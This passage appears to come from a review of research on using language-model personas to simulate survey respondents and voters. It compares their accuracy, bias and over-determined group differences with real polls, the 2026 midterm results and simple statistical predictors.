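| Frequency of prayer | 0.40 |
| Same-sex marriage | 0.33 |
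| Adoption by gay and lesbian couples | 0.24 |
| Immigration status checks on suspects | 0.22 |

The top three questions are nearly the same as asking which party someone supports. Hu and Collier attribute the high figure for the vote to polarization, which has made American voters more predictable and more inclined to behave like others in their group. Even the immigration question has twice the R² of the best text dataset. A persona that includes party can therefore produce a realistic opinion of a president, at least in the United States, but do much worse on an issue that doesn't split along party lines.

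Pohl and colleagues avoided subjects closely tied to personal identity because they wanted people to be able to change their minds. Their profiles also left out party and ideology. Both choices make their study very different from a study of presidential approval.

### How much of this a language model extracts

The regression's R² also gives a target for language models. Hu and Collier had models answer each of the 21 questions as the 600 respondents, using two versions of the profile. One of the best models, Tulu-2-dpo-70b, captured about 81% of the variance that the regression captured. Models with 7 or 13 billion parameters did much worse.

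That is a good result for a model that, unlike the regression, had not learned from any of the survey's answers. But when the regression's R² was below 0.1, the model's R² often dropped to zero. Most of the text datasets are in that range, and many everyday opinions probably are too.

The 81% also doesn't measure whether the simulated answers have the same average and spread as the real ones. Hu and Collier's R² for a model is the squared correlation between its answers and the real ones, which doesn't change if every simulated answer is one point too high, or if the simulated answers are only half as far from the average as the real ones.

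The regression adds up the effects of separate facts and ignores combinations, such as age mattering only among religious people. A method that included them could predict attitudes somewhat better. However, Hu and Collier calculated the regression's R² on the same people they used to fit it, which slightly inflates the figure. The language models they tested are from 2023 and have long been surpassed, so a newer one may get closer to what the profile allows.

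In four of the text datasets, Hu and Collier ran six large models with and without the persona. Adding it reduced the average error by 0.14 and 0.22 of a point on two toxicity datasets and by 0.05 on politeness, all on five-point scales. GPT-4, the most accurate model overall, got slightly worse on both toxicity datasets. Llama-2-70b improved the most, from an R² of 0.17 to 0.40 on one of them. But the raters' characteristics explained only 3% of the variance in that dataset, so most of the gain is very unlikely to have come from information about the rater. Perhaps the longer prompt helped the model judge the texts.

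Personas helped most where people disagreed often but only slightly. If five people rate a comment 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, a persona can shift the model's prediction by a point in the right direction. If they rate it 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the prediction would have to move across the whole scale, and it rarely shifts that far. Where nearly everyone agrees, a good model already predicts the rating well without a persona, so adding one helps little.

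### Personality traits

None of these datasets included personality scores, and Hu and Collier suggest personality as one possible source of the unexplained variance. Psychologists have studied the link between personality and politics for decades, so we can estimate how much personality could add.

The standard reference is a meta-analysis by Sibley, Osborne and Duckitt (2012), which pooled 73 studies of 71,895 people in ten countries. Each study asked people to place themselves on a single scale from left to right. *Political Hearts of Darkness* (Bell, Kowalski and colleagues, 2021) reports the main figures from the meta-analysis. Openness had a correlation of −0.18 with conservatism, so more open people were somewhat further left. Conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.10, and the correlations for the other three traits were all between −0.10 and 0.10.

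Squaring these correlations shows that openness accounts for about 3% of the variance and conscientiousness for about 1%. Even if the five traits were uncorrelated, so that their contributions added up, together they would account for about 7% at most. These figures are for overall political orientation, not opinions on particular issues.

The newer meta-analysis, *Big Five personality traits and voting* (Stahlmann, Hopwood and colleagues, 2025), covers whether people vote, not whom they vote for or what they think. It pooled 17 studies with 65,036 participants and found correlations of 0.05 to 0.10. All five traits were related to people's intention to vote, but only low neuroticism predicted whether they voted. Stahlmann and colleagues put the typical correlation between a trait and an attitude or behaviour at around 0.2, so these correlations are small even for this field.

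They also argue that small effects can matter in practice. In their example, a campaign that would win 610,000 votes by contacting people at random wins 632,400 by targeting extraverts. The extra 22,400 votes could decide a close election. The campaign benefits from a slightly higher success rate across many people, even if it is wrong about almost everyone it contacts. But the same correlation is almost useless for predicting what one particular extravert thinks.

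### The ten-item test

Some of the weakness could come from the personality tests. The one Pohl and colleagues used has only two items per trait. Its developers, Rammstedt and John, gave it to students twice, six weeks apart. According to *Social media addiction*, a later study that used the test, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 for extraversion, 0.77 for conscientiousness, 0.74 for neuroticism, 0.72 for openness and 0.58 for agreeableness. The correlations were lower overall in a representative sample, with openness at 0.62.

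People's answers to the two items for a trait aren't very consistent. In *Big Five Personality Traits Predict Successful Transitions From School to Vocational Education*, a measure of that consistency ranged from 0.35 for agreeableness to 0.55 for extraversion. The paper defends the test, saying that the two items deliberately cover different sides of a trait and that the test predicts outcomes about as well as much longer ones.

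Measurement error weakens correlations, and there is a simple correction for it. Dividing the variance a trait explains by the reliability of the test estimates how much a perfectly measured trait would explain:

R² with perfect measurement = observed R² / reliability

If agreeableness explains 4% of the variance in an attitude and its measure has a reliability of 0.58, measuring it perfectly would raise that to 6.9%. If openness also explains 4%, with a reliability of 0.72, the figure would rise to 5.6%. Either trait alone would still leave over 90% of the variance unexplained.

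Bell and colleagues make a stronger case for long tests. They gave 530 people the 240-item NEO-PI-R personality test and found a correlation of −0.37 between openness and conservatism, twice the average in the meta-analysis. Only two of the 73 pooled studies used the full version of this test, and they found the strongest correlations of all, −0.42 and −0.39. Correlations of this size mean that openness explains 14% to 18% of the variance in conservatism.

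Test length is probably not the whole explanation. The ten-item test has an average correlation of 0.67 with the NEO-PI-R, according to *Problematic Smartphone Use*. If the NEO-PI-R correlates with conservatism at −0.39, and the ten-item test is related to politics only through what it shares with the NEO-PI-R, then the ten-item test should correlate with conservatism at about −0.26. Yet the average across the 73 studies was only −0.18, even though most of them used tests with far more than ten items. *Tell Me Who You Vote for* suggests that another cause is the NEO-PI-R's values subscale, whose items overlap with political attitudes. A persona built from NEO-PI-R scores would therefore contain some of the person's politics labeled as personality, much as a "demographic" profile contains politics when it includes party.

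The same paper warns that most of this research comes from rich Western countries. The link between personality and cultural conservatism seems fairly stable elsewhere, but the link with economic views varies between cultures. In a post-communist country, high openness may therefore be a poor guide to someone's opinion of a basic income.

### Best guesses and random draws

Suppose that opinions on some topic have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and that openness has a correlation of 0.2 with them, the typical figure from Stahlmann and colleagues. Openness then explains 4% of the variance. The expected opinion of a person with a given score is:

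expected opinion = average opinion + correlation × (standard deviations above average in openness) × 1.2

Someone two standard deviations above average is more open than about 98% of people. Their expected opinion is 0.2 × 2 × 1.2 = 0.48, less than half a point from neutral. No other guess based on openness has a smaller average error.

A simulator can give each person the best guess based on their openness score. The simulated opinions then have a standard deviation of 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, a fifth of the real one. Or it can draw each person's answer at random from the answers that people with that score actually give, in proportion to how often they give each one. Opinions among people with the same score have a standard deviation of 1.18, so the random draws restore the full 1.2.

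The table shows the results on the five-point scale if opinions follow a bell curve and each one is rounded to the nearest option. The last two rows show results before rounding.

| | Real people | Best guesses | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 11% | 0% | 11% |
| Disagree | 23% | 2% | 23% |
| Neutral | 32% | 96% | 32% |
| Agree | 23% | 2% | 23% |
| Strongly agree | 11% | 0% | 11% |
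| Standard deviation | 1.2 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.94 | 1.33 |

The best guesses have smaller individual errors, but they produce an unrealistic population in which almost everyone is neutral. The draws produce the right distribution of attitudes, but their errors are about 40% larger because the simulator adds random variation unrelated to the real person's. Neither method predicts individuals well. Guessing 0 for everyone would give an MAE of 0.96, and knowing a person's openness improves on that by only about 2%.

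Best guesses also exaggerate the correlation between the trait and the opinion. Before rounding, openness completely determines the simulated opinion, so the correlation is 1 instead of 0.2, even though the simulator has the average effect of openness exactly right. This may partly explain why language models exaggerate how well labels predict opinions.

The problem shrinks as the predictors improve, because the standard deviation of the best guesses is that of the real answers multiplied by the square root of R². In this example, it would be 0.38 points with an R² of 0.1 and 0.97 points with an R² of 0.66, the figure for approval of the president's economic record. A simulator that gives only best guesses could therefore look quite good on partisan questions and fail on almost everything else.

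Weak predictors can therefore explain errors about individuals, but not a wrong distribution of answers, such as the shortage of strong opinions in the simulations of the 391 British participants. If a model lacks information about how opinion on a topic is distributed, a longer description of each person won't necessarily provide it, but a survey of the population would.

One would expect best guesses to produce that shortage, but Pohl and colleagues did not test whether they were the cause. Their models ran at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely text, so they sometimes gave answers other than the most likely one. Random sampling only gives the right population if the model's probabilities match the real shares. If a model puts 90% on "neutral" and the real share is lower, it will produce too many neutral people however often a researcher samples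 from it.

Survey statisticians face the same choice when respondents skip questions. Filling every gap with a best guess makes the data look more uniform than the population is, so a common method, multiple imputation, fills each gap several times with different plausible values. *Necessary for What?* notes that plausible values can still lead to wrong conclusions if the method that produced them left out a relationship someone later wants to study. If a researcher fills in missing opinions on abortion with random draws based only on age, the overall distribution can be exactly right, but churchgoers in the filled-in data will differ from everyone else only as much as their ages predict.

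## Simulated American voters, from 2023 to the 2026 midterms

Silicon samples first attracted wide interest for predicting how Americans vote, the kind of question that a persona predicts best. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "silicon sampling" and tested the method on GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They turned real respondents' answers to the American National Election Studies into short first-person backstories and looked at which presidential candidate the model named next. *Political Analysis* published the paper in 2023.

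The method tries to get around a problem with training data. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so a model's answers without a persona may lean towards whoever wrote the most. Argyle and colleagues take the mix of people from a representative survey and use the model only to estimate how each kind of person votes:

Republican share = sum over all backstories of (chance that a person with this backstory votes Republican × share of voters with this backstory)

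Suppose half of all voters are rural and half urban, and the model gives rural voters a 90% chance of voting Republican and urban voters 20%. The estimated Republican share is then 55%. If urban people wrote 80% of the training text and nobody corrected for it, the estimate would be 34%. Correcting the mix of rural and urban voters, even with better survey data, wouldn't fix an error in the 20% figure.

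Whether the model gets those chances right depends on what Argyle and colleagues call algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. They set four criteria: readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, readers should be able to infer the backstory's traits from the answers, the answers should follow naturally from the backstory in form and content, and the answers should show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data. They set no numerical threshold for any of these, and they state that algorithmic fidelity doesn't mean the model can simulate a particular individual.

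### What the GPT-3 backstories contained

Each backstory for the voting experiment had up to ten items: race or ethnicity, gender, age, ideology, party identification, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics with family and friends, feelings about the American flag, and state of residence. The last two were unavailable for 2020. The backstories did not include education or income. Because they included ideology and party identification, the results can't show what a model infers from demographics alone.

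GPT-3 then assigned probabilities to the possible endings of a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers counted a Republican vote if the Republican candidate got more than half of the two candidates' combined probability. The table shows how often the counted vote matched the one the real person reported.

| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
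| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Independents who lean to a party | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents who lean to neither party | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The backstories of strong partisans practically contained the answer, but those of pure independents did not, and for them GPT-3 did barely better than random guessing, which would get about 50%. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find pure independents hard to predict, because they are the most torn between the parties and the least interested in politics. That is fair, but it also means that the overall figure of nearly 90% depends heavily on how many voters identify with a party.

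The 2020 result is more impressive in one way, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019 and could not have included the outcome. But a model didn't need news from 2020 to guess that a strong Republican would vote for Donald Trump again. GPT-3 matched the most individuals in 2020, but its population estimate was also at its worst that year. It put Trump's share of the two-party vote at 47.2%, compared with 41.2% among the real respondents, which is a 12-point error in the margin between the candidates.

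Argyle and colleagues also ran the 2016 test with items removed from the backstory, and with single items alone. GPT-3 could predict the vote from either party or ideology, but party was more useful. No single item accounted for all of the accuracy, and including some items, such as state and political interest, made the predictions slightly worse. Without party and ideology, the other eight items together still did better than any single item. Argyle and colleagues call these eight "demographic factors", but they include interest in politics, political discussion and feelings about the flag, so even this reduced backstory doesn't test demographics alone.

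Two other experiments in the paper also included politics in the prompt. In one, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged its lists alongside human ones. They thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They correctly guessed the writer's actual or simulated party for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% expected by chance.

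In the other experiment, GPT-3 received a person's real answers to eleven survey questions and supplied the twelfth. The supplied answers were linked to the other eleven about as strongly as people's own answers were. The average difference in strength was 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this is a signed average, so positive and negative differences can cancel out. Supplying one answer when given eleven real ones is also much easier than inventing a whole respondent.

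Argyle and colleagues suggested a fairly modest use for silicon samples, which was to try out question wordings and hypotheses before paying for a human sample. They noted that the whole four-word exercise had cost $29.

### ChatGPT and the feeling thermometers

In 2023 another team of political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo a more demanding test. They built personas from 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 waves of the same survey and had the model fill in feeling thermometers, which ask people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The groups included the two parties, conservatives, Muslims, Christians and immigrants. These personas did include education and income, along with age, gender, race and marital status. They also gave the person's ideology, party, voter registration and interest in public affairs. The team simulated each respondent 30 times.

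ChatGPT's average ratings were fairly accurate. It ranked the groups in much the same order as people did, and all its averages fell within one standard deviation of the human ones. That is a loose test, because a standard deviation on these thermometers is roughly 20 points.

The simulated ratings varied less than the human ones, which would mislead anyone who used them to plan a survey. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Americans' preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012. In the human data, this preference had grown by 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4. In ChatGPT's answers, it had grown by 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of only 16.1. A researcher relying on the simulation would conclude that 33 partisans are enough for a 99% chance of detecting the change, while the human figures imply that about 300 are needed.

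The team then ran the same regressions on the human and simulated ratings to estimate coefficients, which measure how each characteristic, such as age or income, relates to each rating when the other characteristics stay the same. Of the simulated coefficients, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. So for roughly one coefficient in seven, a researcher using the simulated ratings would have linked a characteristic to warmer feelings towards a group when the human ratings linked it to cooler feelings, or the reverse.

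The simulations reproduced the effect of ideology most accurately. They got the direction of party's effect right but exaggerated its size, a case of over-determination. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, with errors of up to 10 or 20 points. These errors were smaller in the overall averages.

The team also tested two shorter personas, one with only the demographic facts and one with only the political ones. With only the political facts, the average error was practically the same as with the full persona, so age, race and schooling added almost nothing once ChatGPT had the person's politics. With only the demographic facts, the error rose sharply for views of the parties, liberals, conservatives, gay men and lesbians, and Muslims. For views of most racial and religious groups, leaving out politics made little difference.

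The same prompt also gave different results over time. The team ran it in April, June and July 2023, and OpenAI updated the model between the June and July runs. In July, many of the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest were somewhat cooler, and nobody outside the company could tell why. By then, a researcher could no longer have reproduced the April figures with that prompt.

GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5 are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the points about what went into the personas don't depend on the model's age.

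### The case for averages

Sellers of silicon samples can concede most of this. A company choosing a slogan may only need the share of people who like it, and won't care if the simulation gets the effect of marital status wrong. *ai polls are fake polls* (2026), an article in the election newsletter Silver Bulletin, argues that such samples are not polls, but it sets out this defence at some length and accepts that some techniques can reproduce a survey's overall percentages quickly and cheaply.

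Ben Warner, co-founder of the simulation company Electric Twin, told the newsletter that polls and simulations are different tools, and that it is a mistake to expect one to replace the other. Warner also argued that academics' failures don't prove much about commercial systems, which have had far more money and time. Electric Twin makes several predictions for each simulated respondent with different models and prompts, then averages them. In a comparison Warner shared, this method reproduced survey results more accurately than a recent academic one. Even so, Warner would probably not expect other data to predict votes better than asking people how they will vote.

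A competitor, Aaru, goes further and says its simulations are more accurate than polls. Its best-known public test was the 2024 presidential election. The day before the vote, its model had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which Trump won. Its overall forecast gave Harris a 50.5% chance, close to Silver Bulletin's 48.2%, so that one election can't show which forecast was better. Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink said the results were within the margin of error. But a margin of error measures only the chance variation in who gets sampled, and a company can make it as small as it likes by generating more agents, without improving the model.

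The defence based on averages is reasonable, but it depends on the simulated averages being accurate for questions whose real averages aren't already known.

### Why much-polled questions are easiest

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has run a series of tests of simulated respondents. It would benefit commercially if they performed badly, but it also has fresh survey data to compare them with.

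For the first test, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) gave several OpenAI models the demographics, party and ideology of 1,500 actual poll respondents. With the best model, GPT-4o-mini, 39% of simulated respondents approved of President Trump, compared with 42% in the real poll. Its errors were larger for some groups. For example, 85% of simulated Black respondents disapproved of him, compared with 70% in the real poll.

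Morris also asked about a proposal to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes.

| Answer | Real respondents | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Limit zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

In the simulation, a minority position became the majority one and no voters were undecided, when in reality almost three in ten were. A simulated debate that started from these answers would begin with the wrong side ahead and no undecided voters to persuade.

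In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) then tried to build the best simulation they could. They took 1,000 people from American census data and used about 15,000 earlier survey interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, past vote, personal finances and source of news. Since these details are statistical estimates, the agents are closer to an ordinary silicon sample than to twins of known people. GPT-5.4 gave a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions.

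The simulated percentages were off by an average of 1.8 points on the "generic ballot", which asks which party's candidate people would vote for in their congressional district, and by 2.1 points on approval of Trump. Another real poll of 1,000 people might differ by nearly that much. But the error was 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, DC, 11.0 on a choice between tax cuts and social spending, and 12.8 on how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela. Using 5,000 agents instead of 500 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

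Morris and colleagues give two explanations for the good results. First, pollsters have published thousands of polls about Trump, and a model trained on them may have learned the answer before being told about any respondent. Second, answers to such questions follow party lines very closely. Morris and colleagues report that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variance in presidential approval and the generic ballot. That looks high compared with Hu and Collier's 72% for the 2012 vote, but both figures are far above what one would expect for views on zoning.

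The two explanations are hard to separate because the questions pollsters ask most often tend to be partisan. The statehood question suggests that a party divide alone isn't enough. Democrats and Republicans disagree about it, but many people have never given it much thought, so a model given a person's party still has to predict whether that person has a view at all.

Simulating voters works best on questions such as Trump's approval rating, where it is least needed because polls already measure it. A persona's accuracy on that question is little evidence that it will match real voters' opinions on a new local tax, which is much closer to what researchers need when they give an agent a starting belief.

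Despite the good averages, the simulation also made large errors within the parties. It pulled both towards an even split, which produced average errors of 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans. This flattening is the opposite of what ChatGPT did with the feeling thermometers, and of the exaggerated demographic differences that Smith reported for Pew. The direction of the error evidently varies with the model, the prompt and the type of group, so no single correction will fix it.

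### Forecasts for the 2026 midterms

Nearly all of these tests used surveys or elections that had already happened. The result of the 2016 election may appear many times in a model's training data, and a researcher can keep adjusting a prompt until the model gives the known answer. The November 2026 midterms allowed a stricter test, because researchers could run the models before the results existed.

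Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races. The company froze its forecasts five weeks before the vote and compared them with averages of real polls from the same day. For each state, it drew 1,000 personas from a detailed breakdown of the population, adjusted to fit the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate.

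| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (RMSE) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error, or RMSE, is the square root of the average squared error, so it penalises large misses more than the MAE does. It also splits neatly into a shared lean and the errors that remain once the lean is gone:

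RMSE² = (average lean)² + (standard deviation of the errors)²

The remaining error is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the simulated voters and about 5.1 for the polls. So most of the polls' advantage came from a smaller lean towards Republicans, and the simulation was only slightly worse at estimating how the states differed. The 2024 results in its population data helped it do this.

Fourteen races in a single year are too few for a precise ranking, especially as a national swing moves them all in the same direction. The difference in winners called is one race. Still, the simulation did not beat the polls on any of the three measures, even though this was close to a best case for silicon samples, with a current model, personas fitted to recent election data and a strongly partisan question. Verasight's commercial interest could have influenced how it designed the simulation, but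 not the election returns.

The simulated differences between groups were again too small, but their direction was mostly right, with a correlation of 0.79 between the simulated group figures and those of a large survey of voters, to which Verasight itself contributed data. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 also had trouble with independents. A far more capable model still has this trouble when the persona doesn't include a firm party loyalty, which suggests that much of it comes from the missing information.

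The polls themselves had a poor year. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points across the races with nearly complete counts and the national House vote, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. Morris attributes most of this to wrong assumptions about who would turn out. In the September and October surveys that Morris ran with Verasight, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the eventual result. Morris has a stake in those surveys, but the argument shows an advantage of interviewing people. When the forecast failed, the pollsters could look for the reason in real voters' answers, whereas a silicon sample has no such answers beyond those used to build it.

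*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), an academic test published in *PS: Political Science & Politics*, erred in the opposite direction. The researchers simulated one week of polling for the House elections. Each persona had an invented biography and memories of major events, and some also had a selection of news. The model worked through whether to vote and for whom in stages, based on research into how people answer surveys. The researchers then weighted the answers to represent each district and the country.

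The simulation gave the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The richer personas favoured the Democrats more than personas that had only demographics. The polls suggested a shift in that direction, but a much smaller one. The Democratic lead was also larger among personas that received news, though with a lot of uncertainty. Jonaitis and colleagues list a bias to the left among the method's unsolved problems and say that their comparisons don't conclusively establish its accuracy.

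By 2 December the actual Democratic lead in the national House vote had reached 14.2 points, according to Political Wire's *Democrats’ National Lead Keeps Growing* (2026). On that count the simulation missed by 4.5 points and the polling average by 5.5. The simulation's one-point advantage is weak evidence of skill, because a method that leans towards Democrats will look accurate in any year when Democrats beat their polls. Verasight's simulated voters leaned the other way in the same election. Running both methods in a year when Republicans do better than expected would help to separate skill from a lean that happened to match the result.

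## Demographic prompts against simple statistical predictors

A language model's simulation of an individual can be compared with a much simpler predictor, a table of how people with the same demographics usually answer. Chen and colleagues made this comparison on an American survey and an international one. Their language models at best tied with the table on American attitudes and did far worse on values around the world. The models also made group membership look much more important to people's opinions than it is.

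The American data came from the General Social Survey for 2016 to 2024 and covered 14,704 people and ten questions on topics such as happiness, abortion, gun permits and confidence in banks. The international data came from the World Values Survey and covered 91,774 people in 63 countries and 16 questions, most of them on ten-point scales. Four models answered each question as about 100 of these people. One prompt asked for a single answer. Another asked for the probability of every option, and the most probable option counted as the model's guess.

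The researchers built the lookup table from half of the real respondents. The American version grouped people by education, race, sex and political views. If a group had fewer than 20 people, the table used only education and race, and if that group was also too small, it used the most common answer overall. The international table grouped people by country, education and age, and used country alone when a group was too small.

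This is how often each predictor gave the exact answer of a person in the other half:

| Predictor | US attitudes, single answer | US attitudes, probabilities | World values, single answer | World values, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup | 58.9% | 58.9% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 23.6% | 27.7% |
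| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 58.2% | 24.9% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 50.9% | 17.9% | too few valid answers |

The tie on the American survey makes the language models look slightly better than they were, because they received each person's age, region and party, which the lookup ignored. A logistic regression that used every fact in the prompt got 62.2% right, more than any of the language models.

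On the values survey, even the best model matched people's exact answers 11 percentage points less often than the lookup. Exact matches are rare on long scales, so average error is also a useful measure. The gap there was much smaller, with an average error of 1.83 points for the best model and 1.74 for the lookup. The lookup did better even though it always chose the most common answer, which is the best strategy for exact matches but not for average error.

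The models reproduced whole populations more easily than individuals. Asking for probabilities instead of single answers had greatly improved the match with the overall distribution of American answers, and it did the same for world values. On the index where 0 means identical distributions, the three larger models scored between 0.27 and 0.38 with single answers and below 0.05 with probabilities. On the American survey, asking for probabilities hardly changed how many individuals' answers the models predicted correctly.

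### How much of an opinion a group explains

Chen and colleagues then measured how strongly group membership predicted the answers, among real people and in the simulations. They used eta-squared (η²), the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

η² is the variation between groups divided by the total variation. Total variation is the sum of everyone's squared distance from the overall average, and variation between groups is what that sum would be if each person gave their group's average answer. η² ranges from 0, when the groups have the same average, to 1, when everyone within a group gives the same answer but the groups differ.

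Suppose four liberals and four conservatives rate their confidence in banks from 1 (hardly any) to 3 (a great deal).

| | Liberals | Conservatives | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 1, 1, 2, 3 (average 1.75) | 1, 2, 3, 3 (average 2.25) | 0.08 |
| Simulated answers | 1, 1, 1, 2 (average 1.25) | 2, 3, 3, 3 (average 2.75) | 0.75 |

Both rows contain three 1s, two 2s and three 3s, so the overall average is 2 in each. Six of the eight answers are one point away from it, so the total variation is 6. In the real data, each group's average is 0.25 from the overall average, so the variation between groups is 8 × 0.25² = 0.5, and η² is 0.5 / 6, or about 0.08. In the simulation, each group's average is 0.75 away, which gives 8 × 0.75² = 4.5 and an η² of 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. A researcher who checked only the overall distribution would miss this difference.

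Over-determination of this size occurs in real data. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers. For a question on whether women should stay at home while men work, the figures were about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models.

These are the most extreme cases. The median excess on the American survey was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt, and the calculation covered only three of the ten American questions because η² requires ordered answers. The human figures also came from the full survey, while the models' came from about 100 people per question. Small samples raise η² because groups differ a little by chance. With 100 people in seven political categories, η² would average about 6% even if politics had no effect on the answers. Chance can't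 explain a gap as large as the one between 1.5% and 67%, but some of the smaller excesses may be artefacts.

A larger study avoids this problem. Suchecki and Florès (*Answering the persona, not the person*, 2026) built personas of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona included the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and their ratings of 21 personal values, such as following traditions or caring for nature. It did not mention party or ideology. Two models answered 15 questions as each person. The researchers then fitted the same regression to the human and simulated answers, each time testing it on people it had not been fitted to.

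The persona explained 19% of the variation in people's real answers, compared with 70% of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Sample size can't account for the difference, because the sample was large and the methods were identical for people and models.

Part of the explanation is that the models gave something close to a best guess for each persona. But a simulator that gave every persona the average answer of matching people would produce only about 19% of the total human variation. In the models' answers, the variation due to persona equaled 62% of the total human variation for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The models must therefore have exaggerated the differences between people with different personas. Giving each group's most common answer instead of its average can cause this, as in the invented age-only simulation, where small majorities became unanimous.

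The models also weighted the facts in the persona differently than people's own answers did. Personal values accounted for about a third of what the persona could predict in people's answers, but more than half in Gemini's and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence on the models' answers. The prompts always listed the values last, just before the question, which may have given them extra weight.

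This extra influence did not make the models good at predicting individuals. Their answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the people they were simulating. With the same information, the regression could reach a correlation of at most about 0.44, the square root of 0.19.

### Choosing a target group

Over-determination matters most to someone who uses a simulation to decide which group to approach. For each scale, Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of people at the top end. In Sonnet's single answers, the typical gap was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the values survey. Sonnet also picked the wrong group as the highest in 50% of comparisons on the American survey and 72% on the values survey.

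Picking the wrong group does little harm when the groups hardly differ. If 24% of one group trust banks and 22% of another do, a campaign that targets the second reaches a group whose trust is only two points lower. Acting on a division that doesn't exist does more harm. A bank that believed the simulation might write separate advertisements for liberals and conservatives, though the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks actually ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories.

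On the values survey, in 28% of Sonnet's comparisons, the simulated groups differed by at least 25 points while the real groups differed by no more than 10. For two other models, the rate was 41%. These rates are probably too high, because chance widens the gap between the highest and lowest of several small groups. But some gaps are clearly too large to be due to chance. For example, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should provide for everyone, while simulated people differed by 74.

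Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the two Claude models' answers to the American questions, while rerunning the same prompt changed 1% to 3%. Over-determination was worse in the larger model, Sonnet, whose typical excess was greater than Haiku's.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to demographic prompting. They did not train models on survey data, show them examples of real answers or write detailed life histories. The American profiles included party and political views, but the models still failed to beat simple predictors. The international profiles gave only age, sex, education, country and whether the person lived in a town, and there the models did much worse. The two surveys differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the lack of political information.

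Exaggerated group differences are not universal, since Verasight's simulated voters showed the opposite fault, flattening.

### Opinions that fit together too well

If a model derives every opinion from the same few facts about a person, those opinions will also be too strongly correlated. A simulated conservative will take the conservative side on guns, abortion, taxes and climate, whereas a real one may well disagree with that side on one or two.

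Political scientists call the strength of these links constraint. When constraint is high, a person's view on one issue is a good guide to their views on others. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that consistent ideologies mainly occur among people who follow politics closely.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured constraint in two ways, both starting from the correlations between every pair of questions. The first is the share of all variation that a single underlying scale can capture, such as a scale from left to right. Statisticians call this scale the first principal component. If every pair of questions had the same correlation r, its share would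 be:

share = (1 + (number of questions − 1) × r) / number of questions

One scale would capture about 12% of the variation in answers to 52 questions if the correlation between each pair were 0.1, and 51% if it were 0.5.

The second measure uses the determinant of the table of correlations, a single number that reflects all the correlations at once. For two questions with correlation r, it equals 1 − r², which is 1 when the answers are uncorrelated and 0 when one answer completely determines the other. This measure can detect strong correlations between a few questions that have little to do with the main scale.

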